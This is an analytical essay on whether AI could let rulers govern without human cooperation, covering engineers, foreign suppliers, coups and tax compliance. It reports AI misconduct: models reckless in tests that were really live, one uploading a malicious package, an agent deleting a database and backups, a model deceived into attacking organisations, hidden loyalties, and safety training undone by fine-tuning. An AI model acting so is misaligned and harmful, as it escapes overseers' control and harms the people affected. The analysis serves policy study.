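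Xi Jinping called for more anti-corruption tools in January 2025, and guidelines on using AI to detect corruption in public bidding followed, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. That same month, an anti-corruption agency in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged several projects' tenders. A local investigator said there were too many tenders for people to check them all, but investigators still had to build the case and detain the administrator. A ruler who monitors officials this way therefore needs a second group of officials with no reason to protect the first.

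### Replacing officials

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto the set of a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign. In October 2024, Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were computer-generated, and that they need no salary and nobody will arrest them. Gunitsky and Schneier begin their article with these two events, but Ovsyannikova was an editor, so replacing presenters would not have replaced her. An editor on a computer-generated broadcast could not interrupt it by running onto the set, but may be able to change what the presenter says.

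The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan to give half of its government's work to AI agents is far more ambitious. According to the Dubai Media Office, the agents will carry out tasks and make decisions autonomously. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) adds that human intervention will be minimal. Gunitsky's account of the plan is accurate, but the target is a share of services, not of officials. A ministry could help meet it by letting an agent renew driving licences while the same officials still decide whom to deport.

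The government will also assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their progress, much as communist party secretaries had a reason to report that their districts were calm. The two-year plan runs until the spring of 2028. Official statements such as the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* confirm that the plan is a priority, but they cannot yet show how many decisions AI will take over from people.

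Farrell and Shalizi doubt that such plans can produce a government without people. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe large language models as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. They argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making. A model's answers draw on text that huge numbers of people wrote, so its user is dealing with those people through the model. With the right access, researchers can trace an answer back to particular texts.

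If Corvia automated its residence permits, applicants would no longer meet a clerk, but people would still have written the rules, made the past decisions the software learned from, and handled the appeals. Farrell and Shalizi are right that removing the clerk does not remove all the people. However, most of the people who remain in their account have no power over the ruler. A clerk could refuse to sign a warrant, but a novelist whose books helped train a model cannot stop an arrest by refusing to write another. A bureaucracy could therefore depend on the past work of millions of people while employing very few who could disobey.

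### Engineers whose work the ruler cannot check

Gunitsky and Schneier call the engineers who build, maintain and retrain a ruler's AI systems "digital praetorians", after the Roman palace guard. They can decide which threats the systems flag, what gets censored and whom the police arrest, and the ruler and his circle may not notice. A general has to move troops to act against a ruler, while an engineer might only have to raise the risk score at which the software alerts the police.

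Their example is the mutiny of June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow. President Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a future mutiny, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. Such sabotage would have helped Prigozhin less than it might help plotters whose conspiracy was still secret, because his men drove up a motorway while people filmed them.

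Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that governments already recognise their dependence on engineers. When IT specialists began leaving the country after the invasion, the Kremlin let tech workers defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It also gave IT workers waivers when Putin ordered mobilisation that September. A surveillance system may need only a few engineers, but Gunitsky argues that a government cannot know in advance which ones, or train replacements quickly, so it has to keep the whole pool they come from. If he is right, Corvia's president might have to reward thousands of programmers to be sure of keeping six.

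Russia may have made its concessions to programmers to keep the economy working during the war. In September 2022 the defence ministry also exempted some employees of banks, telecommunications companies and major media organisations from mobilisation, and most Russian programmers had nothing to do with surveillance. The episode is good evidence that a dictator will make concessions to keep skilled people who can easily leave, but weak evidence that he fears what they might do to his software.

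A ruler who cannot judge engineers' work can also have them check one another's work. Software companies commonly require a second programmer to approve each change. Suppose each of Corvia's camera engineers has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to work in a crisis and a 2 per cent chance of being willing to tamper with the system, and that they make these choices independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that the work stops | Chance that tampering goes unnoticed |
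|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 10% | 2% |
| Four engineers, each able to make changes alone | 0.01% | 8% |
| Four engineers, with two needed for every change | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Hiring more engineers protects the president against refusal but gives him more people who might betray him. Requiring two of them for each change greatly reduces the risk of betrayal and only slightly increases the risk of refusal. If he has four engineers, none of them is then indispensable. But engineers who work together share grievances and may act together, like police officers at one station who refuse to break up a march. The method also requires several people who understand the same system, and a small country may have only one or two.

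### Companies that know more than the state

The engineers often work for a company. Gunitsky notes that even in China, private firms such as DeepSeek and Baidu, rather than the party or the state, build the most advanced models.

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) examines this problem in the United States, where private experts develop much of the technology for autonomous weapons. A government wants these experts to work hard and not to develop or use the technology in ways it opposes, such as letting it reach a rival state. But the most competent experts are the hardest to control, and strict control makes them less useful. Johansen and Kruck expect the government's choice between competence and control to depend on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the country's rivalry with other powers is.

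| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Develop the technology jointly with companies | Build the state's own expertise |
| **Strong technological change** | Rely on voluntary guidelines | Impose binding rules, monitoring and penalties |

The United States has moved from joint development to voluntary guidelines, then to attempts to build its own expertise, and then to binding rules. Johansen and Kruck do not expect it to settle on any of these approaches, because a government that gains control loses some competence and soon wants that competence back.

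They make this prediction for advanced democracies, but a dictator can threaten a company's owners in ways a democracy cannot. Threats can keep engineers at their desks, but they can't easily make engineers come up with good ideas, and a ruler who cannot judge the work may not notice that it has got worse. According to Johansen and Kruck, the trade-off disappears if a country has too little private expertise to be worth encouraging. Corvia may be such a country, and if so, its president has to look abroad for expertise.

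### Foreign models and chips

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. The UAE's largest AI project is a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Gunitsky compares such companies to the foreign guards rulers hired because the guards had no local following. An engineer in California is unlikely to side with a general in the ruler's country, but has to obey American law.

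A government can quickly cut off a rented model, as customers of the American company Anthropic found out in June 2026. Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the company's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut off access for everyone because, as Schneier explained that month in *The Guardian*, it could not tell foreigners from Americans. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A foreign police ministry that had built its surveillance on either model would have lost access for more than two weeks, even if no US official had considered that ministry.

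The order covered only two models, however, and a ministry with access to another could have switched to it. A ruler can also download a model and run it on his own computers, so that its developer cannot withdraw it. The best downloadable models are some months behind the leading ones, but this matters little for sorting messages or comparing officials' records. Running the model himself does require his own engineers, so he replaces his dependence on the foreign company with greater dependence on people at home.

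Chips are harder to replace than models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Russia and North Korea still get chips despite sanctions, but The Insider reports that both have to import them through semi-legal schemes and pay extra. A ban on chips also takes effect slowly, because chips already in a data centre can run for years. A supplier who refuses to sell chips can therefore stop a ruler from expanding or renewing his system, but usually cannot help protesters already in the streets.

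### When AI does the engineering

Gunitsky and Schneier assume that AI systems will need human engineers for the foreseeable future. Gunitsky says a prominent AI researcher told him in the summer of 2026 that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Recent progress favours the researcher's view, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research.

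The engineers are powerful because the ruler cannot judge their work, and AI can also help with that. In April 2026 Schneier and Barath Raghavan described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in important software that thousands of developers had missed, and turned them into working attacks without expert guidance. Looking for a weakness that an engineer has planted is similar work. Corvia's president could have a model inspect every change to the camera system, although he would have to trust whoever installed the model.

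The ruler would probably still want some engineers for emergencies. Raghavan and Schneier describe an AI agent that hit a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. A secret police force that lost its files this way would need somebody who could rebuild them. If AI did all the ordinary maintenance, the engineers on call would get little practice, and there would be fewer of them each year.

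Forethought considers a more extreme case, in which the leaders of an AI project replace their employees with AI systems loyal to them alone. The employees could then no longer object or refuse to take part. A ruler who was not running the project himself could be worse off than if he had to trust a hundred engineers. He would need very few people, but the one executive who controlled the AI would be indispensable, and that executive would have no colleagues left to report him.

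A president who took personal control of the AI could avoid depending on that executive, but he would still need the physical equipment. AI can write a new program in an afternoon, but building a chip factory takes years, even for experienced companies, and its machines come from suppliers in several countries. Corvia could therefore stop needing its programmers long before it stopped needing TSMC. It would also need people to replace batteries and clean cameras until robots could do that. Those workers are numerous and easy to replace, so the president would have much less to fear from any one of them than from the executive.

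## Would the machines obey whoever commands them?

A president who replaces his palace guard with machines no longer has to worry about what the guards think of him. He still has to know whose orders the machines will follow and which orders they will refuse. That depends on their training and on who can reach the controls.

### Singular loyalty

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group above law and institutions. The idea is central to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A leader has to earn and keep a human officer's allegiance, but a developer could train allegiance into an AI system and copy the system as often as the leader liked.

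Illegal orders have often failed because soldiers or officials refused to carry them out. If machines loyal only to a general or head of state did those jobs, that leader could stage a coup without anyone else's consent. After the coup, similar machines could do the work of people who went on strike.

Davidson and his co-authors do not expect military AI to put loyalty to a leader above the law by default, because many people will press for it to follow the law. They worry that leaders will obtain such loyalty through steps that look legitimate. In one of their scenarios, a country in a crisis hurries to buy robots that replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developer trains them to obey both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

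The argument assumes that AI outperforms top human experts, that robots can replace soldiers, and that armies and governments have deployed both. Progress since April 2025 has been much faster in software than in robots, so the first assumption now looks safer than the second. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a summary of an interview with Davidson, gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. That number is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases to calculate it from.

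Forethought also considers hidden loyalties, where a system appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. The person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company, whose systems would help build later ones and could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a particular moment. In 2025 Forethought thought it would still be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. Hidden loyalties also threaten dictators, because a ruler cannot easily tell whether the machines he buys are loyal to him.

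### Limits that a developer builds in

Corvia's president would have to start with somebody else's model, and the developer may have trained it to refuse some of his orders.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ruled out any use of them for persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement where instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red lines were unchanged and that the chain of command, which ranks the people whose instructions count, was fundamentally the same.

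Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes that ranking. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A police ministry that rented the model would be a developer or a user, and neither can remove a red line. The updated spec also forbids a model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the work.

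Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character than on rules and directly addresses the problem of the loyal guard. Anthropic reasons that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic itself asks. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

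These documents show what the developers want, not what the models will do under pressure. Forethought warns that people can still talk models out of their limits, and that misuse may look like ordinary work in any one session. Sorting messages for a post office, for example, is much the same task as sorting them for the secret police. Forethought therefore recommends that developers also review records of use over time.

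In its undated principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it will not help governments with mass domestic surveillance, or with systems that decide by themselves whether someone meets the legal standard for arrest or detention. But its definition of mass surveillance refers to "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and to retaliation for the lawful exercise of rights. A ruler who controls the legislature can authorise the monitoring and make protest unlawful.

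The principles also require human judgement over the use of force. People must set the type of target, the area, the time limit and other constraints, but they need not decide on every shot. One commander could do all of that alone, so the requirement does not necessarily involve more than one person. OpenAI's separate commitment to avoid concentrating power would count against a system run by one commander, and the company says it may end a partnership with a government that keeps departing from the principles.

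### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly in late February that the company would not give in. According to DW, he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that AI was not yet reliable enough to control deadly weapons without a human in ultimate charge. His objection to surveillance does not depend on how well the models work, so only his objection about weapons will weaken as the technology improves.

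Earlier the same day, the Pentagon had said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). The dispute was therefore largely about who would decide which uses were acceptable.

Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract, and the government went further than cancelling it. *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products within six months. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* dates the formal notice to 4 March and calls it unprecedented against an American company. Anthropic challenged the designation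 in court, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*.

The newsletter Memorandum reports that OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network on the day the government shut Anthropic out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had the same red lines. A government gains little by switching if every capable supplier really keeps the same limits, but if one relaxes them, the others' refusals only delay and inconvenience the government. The six-month deadline suggests that even a powerful customer needs time to replace a model its staff already use.

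### Machines that misjudge their situation

A machine can accept an order and still do something its commander never wanted. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

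The models had evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. If anything, the models had followed their instructions too single-mindedly, rather than rebelling against them.

A ruler should be alarmed that armed machines could mistake a real situation for a test. If Corvia's president held an exercise in which they cleared a public square, a machine that mistook the real crowd for a simulated one could start a massacre and perhaps a revolution. A human guard might make the same mistake, but he would probably notice once someone was hurt. OpenAI's October 2026 rules require a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in an apparent test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects.

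An enemy can also cause this kind of confusion deliberately. In November 2025 an AI company disclosed that a state-linked attacker had got one of its models to obey by falsely telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. According to the Modern War Institute, the model then did most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, with people involved at only a handful of points.

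### When a rival takes the controls

In a human army, a general's order passes through many officers, each of whom turns it into smaller orders and can question, delay or refuse it. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how automation removes these people one layer at a time. One pilot can already direct several drones that replace human wingmen. Software can then coordinate the drones, and more software can coordinate those groups, until only the person at the top is left.

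Illegal and forged orders then meet no resistance down the chain of command. Torges argues that the danger depends on how few points control a decisive share of the force. Foreign hackers, disloyal insiders or the AI itself could exploit those points. Forethought adds that if one company's AI designs most of the machines, they may share flaws, so one attack could disable or capture many of them.

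Automation changes the guardianship dilemma because the machines obey anyone who passes their check of the commander's identity. A colonel who wanted to turn Corvia's old palace guard against the president had to win over its officers, any of whom might have reported him. To turn the new guard, he might need only to get the president's passwords or force the president at gunpoint to give the orders.

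The president also has to decide whether the machines should obey him personally or the office he holds. If they obey the office, they will obey whoever takes it from him, but if they obey him personally, his generals have to wonder what the machines will do when he dies.

### Lawful orders and rival commanders

*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) explores why making machines refuse illegal orders may not be enough of a safeguard. In the simplest case, General Rennick commands a corps of armed machines through a coordinating AI. He says that foreign intelligence has compromised the government, and orders the corps to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon and to disperse protesters. Unlike a rifle, this AI could refuse if developers trained it to understand military doctrine and turn down such orders.

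Davidson then supposes that the general has a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluding that the deployment is lawful. The executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, but does not know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. It may help with a coup if it defers, but refusing would put its own legal judgement above that of a legitimate human authority.

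If the machines deferred to a legal office on whether orders are lawful, plotters would have a much easier task, because they would only have to corrupt that office instead of persuading thousands of soldiers. But if the machines relied on their own judgement, the people who trained them would have enormous influence, since their view of the law would govern the whole army.

In another of Davidson's cases, the order is lawful. Machines do all the fighting for the American military, but thousands of officers each command a small part of the force, so nobody can direct all of it without many others' cooperation. Someone with full legal authority orders an AI to put the whole force under the control of a single terminal. Whoever held that terminal, including a thief, could then direct the whole force without any safeguards.

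An AI that only checked legality would build the terminal. One that refused every order that concentrated power would also block ordinary reforms, such as merging two police forces, and would give its developer a veto over elected governments. As a compromise, the AI could refuse only extreme orders, and only until both a court and the legislature had approved them. That could work where those bodies are independent, but in Corvia the president would quickly get both approvals.

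Davidson also lists an unclear chain of command as a case where deferring to human authority fails. For example, Corvia's parliament might vote to remove the president, who declares the vote void. Human officers would watch one another and try to join the winning side, as Singh found in his study of coups. Copies of the same AI with the same information would probably reach the same conclusion within seconds. The entire force might then follow one side because of a sentence a developer wrote years before.

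The machines could instead stay out of the dispute until somebody resolved it, but in practice this would favor the side with more armed humans.

### Who decides, and who can retrain the machine?

Developers now largely decide what their models refuse. OpenAI seems uneasy about this. Its national security principles say that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI, and its Model Spec warns against models that privately decide what society should choose. A legislature could take over some of these decisions from the companies in a democracy, but the same transfer in a dictatorship would give them to the ruler.

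A ruler who holds a copy of the model can try to change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples. Forethought accepts that any fine-tuning could make a model act against its original rules, and says that protecting against this needs more research. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than a dollar, could undo much of the safety training of a leading commercial model of the time. The Llama experiment with Chinese state media also shows that retraining can shift a model's political answers.

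Developers could try to build models that resist retraining, but this would make mistakes much harder to correct. Davidson lists submitting to retraining and preventing harm among the aims that can conflict. OpenAI has chosen correction by requiring its models to support oversight and shutdown. This is probably the safer choice while models still misjudge their situation as badly as they did in the 2026 tests. But then the main protection against a dictator retraining a model has to be keeping him from getting it.

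A developer that hosts its model can at least monitor how it is used. But once a ruler has downloaded a model, his engineers can remove its built-in limits, and they could also make it loyal to whomever they choose.

### Keeping several people necessary

Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests either having separate groups of machines answer to different officers or requiring several people to approve any action by a large group. The table compares these two options using invented numbers.

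| Arrangement | People needed to use the whole force | What one person can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 1 | Use all of it |
| Four commanders, each with a quarter | 4 | Use a quarter of it |
| Five commanders, any three of whom must approve an order | 3 | Nothing |

Dividing the army among four commanders may be a poor safeguard, because a quarter of it can be enough for a coup if the rest stays in barracks. Requiring joint approval protects better against one plotter or one stolen password. But any three of the five approvers could stop the force from acting in an emergency, and a president who appointed five relatives would be little more constrained than before. Forethought also suggests that courts could veto unlawful orders.

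Buying the machines from several independent suppliers would stop one company with hidden loyalties from controlling the whole force, but only if the suppliers do not all rely on the same company's AI to design them. A dictator might also adopt this arrangement for his own protection, since it resembles the second armies of Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

Audits could help find hidden loyalties if independent experts had access to the model, its training data and its training code. A digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the model's contents, would show whether anyone had altered the model after the audit. The fingerprint cannot show that the original model was safe, and auditors whose own AI is much weaker than the developer's may miss a well-hidden loyalty.

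*Law-Following AI*, a legal article, argues that government AI agents may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders unless developers design them to obey the law. Such a design would constrain a ruler where courts can rule against the government, but much less where the ruler writes the law. Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and they could refuse. A ruler might try to get around the rule by calling protesters foreign agents, but compliance with it would be easier to test than obedience to the whole of the law.

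Torges distinguishes safeguards by whom they protect. Commanders readily accept measures that authenticate their orders or limit the damage from a hacked machine, because these measures protect their control. They resist checks on their own orders, such as requiring a second person's approval, and usually no one can introduce such checks without their agreement. Corvia could therefore have an army that was very hard to hack but still obeyed one man without question.

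Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove these arrangements, but replies that some would be hard to remove alone. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing information or a share in decisions. Leaders would also find it harder to justify removing safeguards that impose little burden. Many potential usurpers are opportunists who might never try to seize power if the means were not readily available. Finally, leaders have a common interest in preventing anyone from seizing power when they do not know which of them might one day be able to.

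The Pentagon dispute only partly supports the point about contracts. The government could not make Anthropic accept new terms, but it could punish the company and sign with another. The point about opportunists is stronger, because a leader who would have to dismantle several safeguards in public has more chances to fail or reconsider.

The appeal to common interest is least useful for Corvia, because its president already knows he is in power. Forethought limits its analysis of safeguards to democracies, although it thinks many of the principles apply more widely. Corvia's president would find it hardest to remove safeguards that foreigners control, such as a developer's refusal to give him a copy of its model.

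## Can force alone keep a population obeying?

Even if every machine in Corvia's new police force obeys the president, the country's 20 million inhabitants still do most of what he wants without a machine beside them. They pay taxes, stop at checkpoints and stay indoors during a curfew, some of them because they think they should. Cheap monitoring can replace much of this willingness for acts that are easy to check, such as paying tax on a salary. It works badly for acts that are hard to check, such as doing a job well, and it can fail quickly if many people disobey at once.

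### Does power rest on consent?

The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed La Boétie's argument in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp argued that a ruler's power comes from other people's work, knowledge, money and belief in his authority, so it lasts only as long as they obey. They may obey from habit, self-interest, a sense of duty or fear. Sharp counted even obedience out of fear as a choice, because a person can refuse and accept the punishment.

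In that sense, a slave who cuts cane because an overseer has a whip also consents, which is far from what the word usually means. In Jamaica around 1800, enslaved people outnumbered whites by roughly ten to one. At Christmas 1831, up to 60,000 of them joined a revolt that began as a strike for wages. Soldiers and militiamen crushed it within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. The revolt helped to persuade Parliament to abolish slavery two years later, and enslaved people in Haiti had already won their freedom by fighting for it. But slavery had by then lasted in Jamaica under British rule since 1655, without anything most people would call consent.

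In *On Violence* (1970), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that violence can destroy power but cannot create it. By power she meant people's ability to act together, whereas violence depends on weapons and other instruments. She claimed that no government had ever relied on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needed secret police and informers. Slave owners, she argued, controlled a much larger number of people by organising and supporting one another.

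Jamaica fits Arendt's claim better than Sharp's, because the owners needed willing militiamen far more than willing slaves. The German occupation of Poland from 1939 to 1945 also fits Arendt's claim better. Germany had no Polish government to work through and faced one of the largest resistance movements in Europe. It killed between five and six million Polish citizens, about half of them Jews, and held the country until the Soviet army drove it out. Germany needed far fewer officials and soldiers to keep order in Denmark, where the government cooperated until August 1943, but an occupier with enough loyal soldiers could do without willing compliance for years.

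Arendt thought robot soldiers might overturn her conclusion, because they could let one man destroy anyone he liked by pushing a button, without human help. But she was writing about destruction, and most rulers want people to do things as well as stop resisting.

### Keeping bargains and paying like everyone else

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a history of taxation from republican Rome to modern Australia, the political scientist Margaret Levi described taxpayers' usual behaviour as quasi-voluntary compliance, meaning that they choose to pay but the state punishes those it catches not paying. She argued that people choose to pay when they think the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and expect others to pay too. In Australia in the 1970s, for example, rich people openly used schemes to avoid income tax, and the courts often let them. Other taxpayers then became less willing to pay.

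Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, later distinguished trust in a government from belief in its right to rule. Someone with neither will comply only under coercion. Someone who trusts the government will comply if it also makes free-riders comply, who would otherwise take the benefits without paying. Someone who also believes the government is legitimate will comply without threats or any assurance that others will comply. All three may file the same tax return, and Levi admits that it would be overwhelmingly difficult to vary these conditions and see who stops paying.

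The differences are easier to see in military service because it is a much greater burden than a tax bill. During the world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers, while French-speaking Canadians resisted. Levi explains that French speakers thought the government had broken its promises on bilingual education. They also feared that officers would give orders only in English, which some French speakers did not understand.

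Monitoring affects only part of this bargain. If Corvia's tax office could detect every evader, honest taxpayers would know that their neighbours were paying too, and might resent the tax less. Automated enforcement could therefore make people more willing to comply with a ruler they trust. But it would not persuade taxpayers that the president will spend the money on the roads he promised.

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the social psychologist Tom Tyler tested how much people's views of authority affect whether they obey the law. His team telephoned 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents in the spring of 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and how likely they thought they were to be caught. They also asked whether people thought these acts were wrong and whether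 they felt obliged to obey the police and courts. Tyler concluded in *Obeying the Law in America* that both legitimacy and personal morality influenced compliance. According to Hamilton's 1991 review in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, these two factors dominated people's decisions about whether to comply, and people's sense of legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities used fair procedures.

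Hamilton praised the repeated interviews, which few such studies had, but warned that other causes could explain the same answers. She also suspected that the findings might hold only in stable, prosperous democracies. She wrote that when people are short of potatoes, letting them speak freely about potatoes may no longer give the authorities more time.

Later researchers disagree about whether fair treatment causes people to obey. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) finds encouraging evidence that it improves opinions of the police, but expects only modest effects on obedience to the law. *The limits of procedural justice* (Thacher) accepts that perceived fairness and legitimacy are associated, but finds little evidence that fairer policing would substantially increase cooperation. *Procedural justice theory* (Posch) reports support for the theory from a randomised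 trial in Scotland and several online experiments. The experiments have a stronger design than Tyler's interviews, but the online ones measure whether people say they would obey, not whether they do.

Tyler's study is also limited as evidence about a ruler with good cameras. Someone who dropped litter in Chicago in 1984 had almost no chance of being caught, so the finding that fear mattered little there does not show that it would matter little where the police saw everything.

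### From a 2 per cent chance of detection to near certainty

Tax is a better test because the chance of detection varies so much from one kind of income to another. The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo set out the standard model in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In a simplified version, a person owes tax of t and considers hiding it. The tax office discovers the evasion with probability p, then collects the tax and a penalty of π times the tax. Compared with paying honestly, the evader gains t if nobody notices and loses πt otherwise. The expected gain is

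(1 − p)t − pπt = t × (1 − p(1 + π)).

Suppose a Corvian plumber owes 1,000 crowns in tax, the chance of an audit that would uncover evasion is 2 per cent, and the penalty equals the tax evaded. Cheating gains the plumber 960 crowns on average. If the chance of detection rises to 98 per cent, cheating costs the plumber 960 crowns on average. A plumber who cares only about the average outcome will pay the tax once the chance of detection exceeds 50 per cent.

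The taxpayers in Allingham and Sandmo's model dislike risk, so they hide less income than this plumber would, but they still hide some whenever the average gain from cheating is positive. Tax offices audit very few people. In the United States, they audit well under 1 per cent of individual returns a year. The model therefore seems to predict far more cheating than there is. Most people may pay willingly, or their chance of being caught may be much higher than the audit rate.

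American figures favour the explanation based on detection. Employers report wages to the tax authority and deduct tax before the worker is paid. Banks and other firms report some other income without deducting tax, and nobody reports most of what a sole trader earns. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives the share of each kind of income that people misreport:

| Kind of income | Share misreported |
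|---|---|
| Wages, which employers report and withhold tax from | 1% |
| Income that others report, without withholding | 6% |
| Income that nobody or hardly anybody reports | 55% |

These rates come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted for income the auditors probably missed. The IRS projected them to 2022 by assuming that behaviour had not changed. Its next update is late, and EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) confirms that the 2022 figures were still the newest in November 2026. The agency also says that Americans pay 85 per cent of their taxes "voluntarily and timely", but this includes tax that employers withhold from wages.

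People who dislike paying tax may choose to work for themselves, so the table could partly reflect differences between people. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues dealt with much of this problem in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), with an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half without warning and did not audit the other half. The next year it wrote to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that they had a 50 per cent chance of an audit.

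NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that people evaded tax on less than 1 per cent of the income that third parties also reported. The rate was about 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported, or about 42 per cent in the study's published version. This income was 5 per cent of the total but accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion the auditors found. People declared more of it the year after an audit, and threatening letters also led people to declare more.

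Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay their taxes mainly because they cannot easily cheat. That is convincing for wages, but Danes also declared more than half of the income that nobody else reported, and the experiment can't show how many did so out of honesty and how many because they overestimated the risk of being caught. Third parties also have to report truthfully. An employer who pays staff in cash and reports nothing can protect thousands of evaders, so the government depends on firms to watch their own workers and customers.

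Research on ordinary crime usually finds much weaker effects of detection than the tax studies do. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) reviews this research and concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment matters more than its speed or severity. In one study of drug laws, perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. Another researcher suggests that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect. Tyler also describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that worked until drivers realised the police still caught hardly anyone.

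The two bodies of research are compatible if people mostly ignore small risks and respond to large ones. A police force that raised the chance of detection from 2 to 10 per cent might see little more obedience, while one that raised it to 98 per cent might see nearly everyone obey. The second change could be easier to make with software, as it is with wages, because software can check every record instead of a sample.

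### Acts that are hard to check

The tax model assumes that the authorities never punish an honest person. Without that assumption, it shows why surveillance suits some kinds of obedience better than others. Let e be what it costs a person to comply, F the penalty, p the chance of punishment for someone who disobeys and q the chance for someone who complies. A self-interested person complies if

(p − q) × F > e.

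The threat depends on the difference between p and q. If the authorities punish obedient and disobedient people at the same rate, nobody gains by obeying, however severe the penalty is. The table shows four invented cases from Corvia.

| Task | Chance of punishment for disobeying | Chance of punishment for complying | Smallest penalty that works, as a multiple of the cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
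| Paying tax on wages | 99% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Staying home during a curfew | 95% | 1% | 1.1 |
| Inspecting bridges carefully | 10% | 8% | 50 |
| Suggesting an improvement nobody asked for | 1% | 1% | No penalty works |

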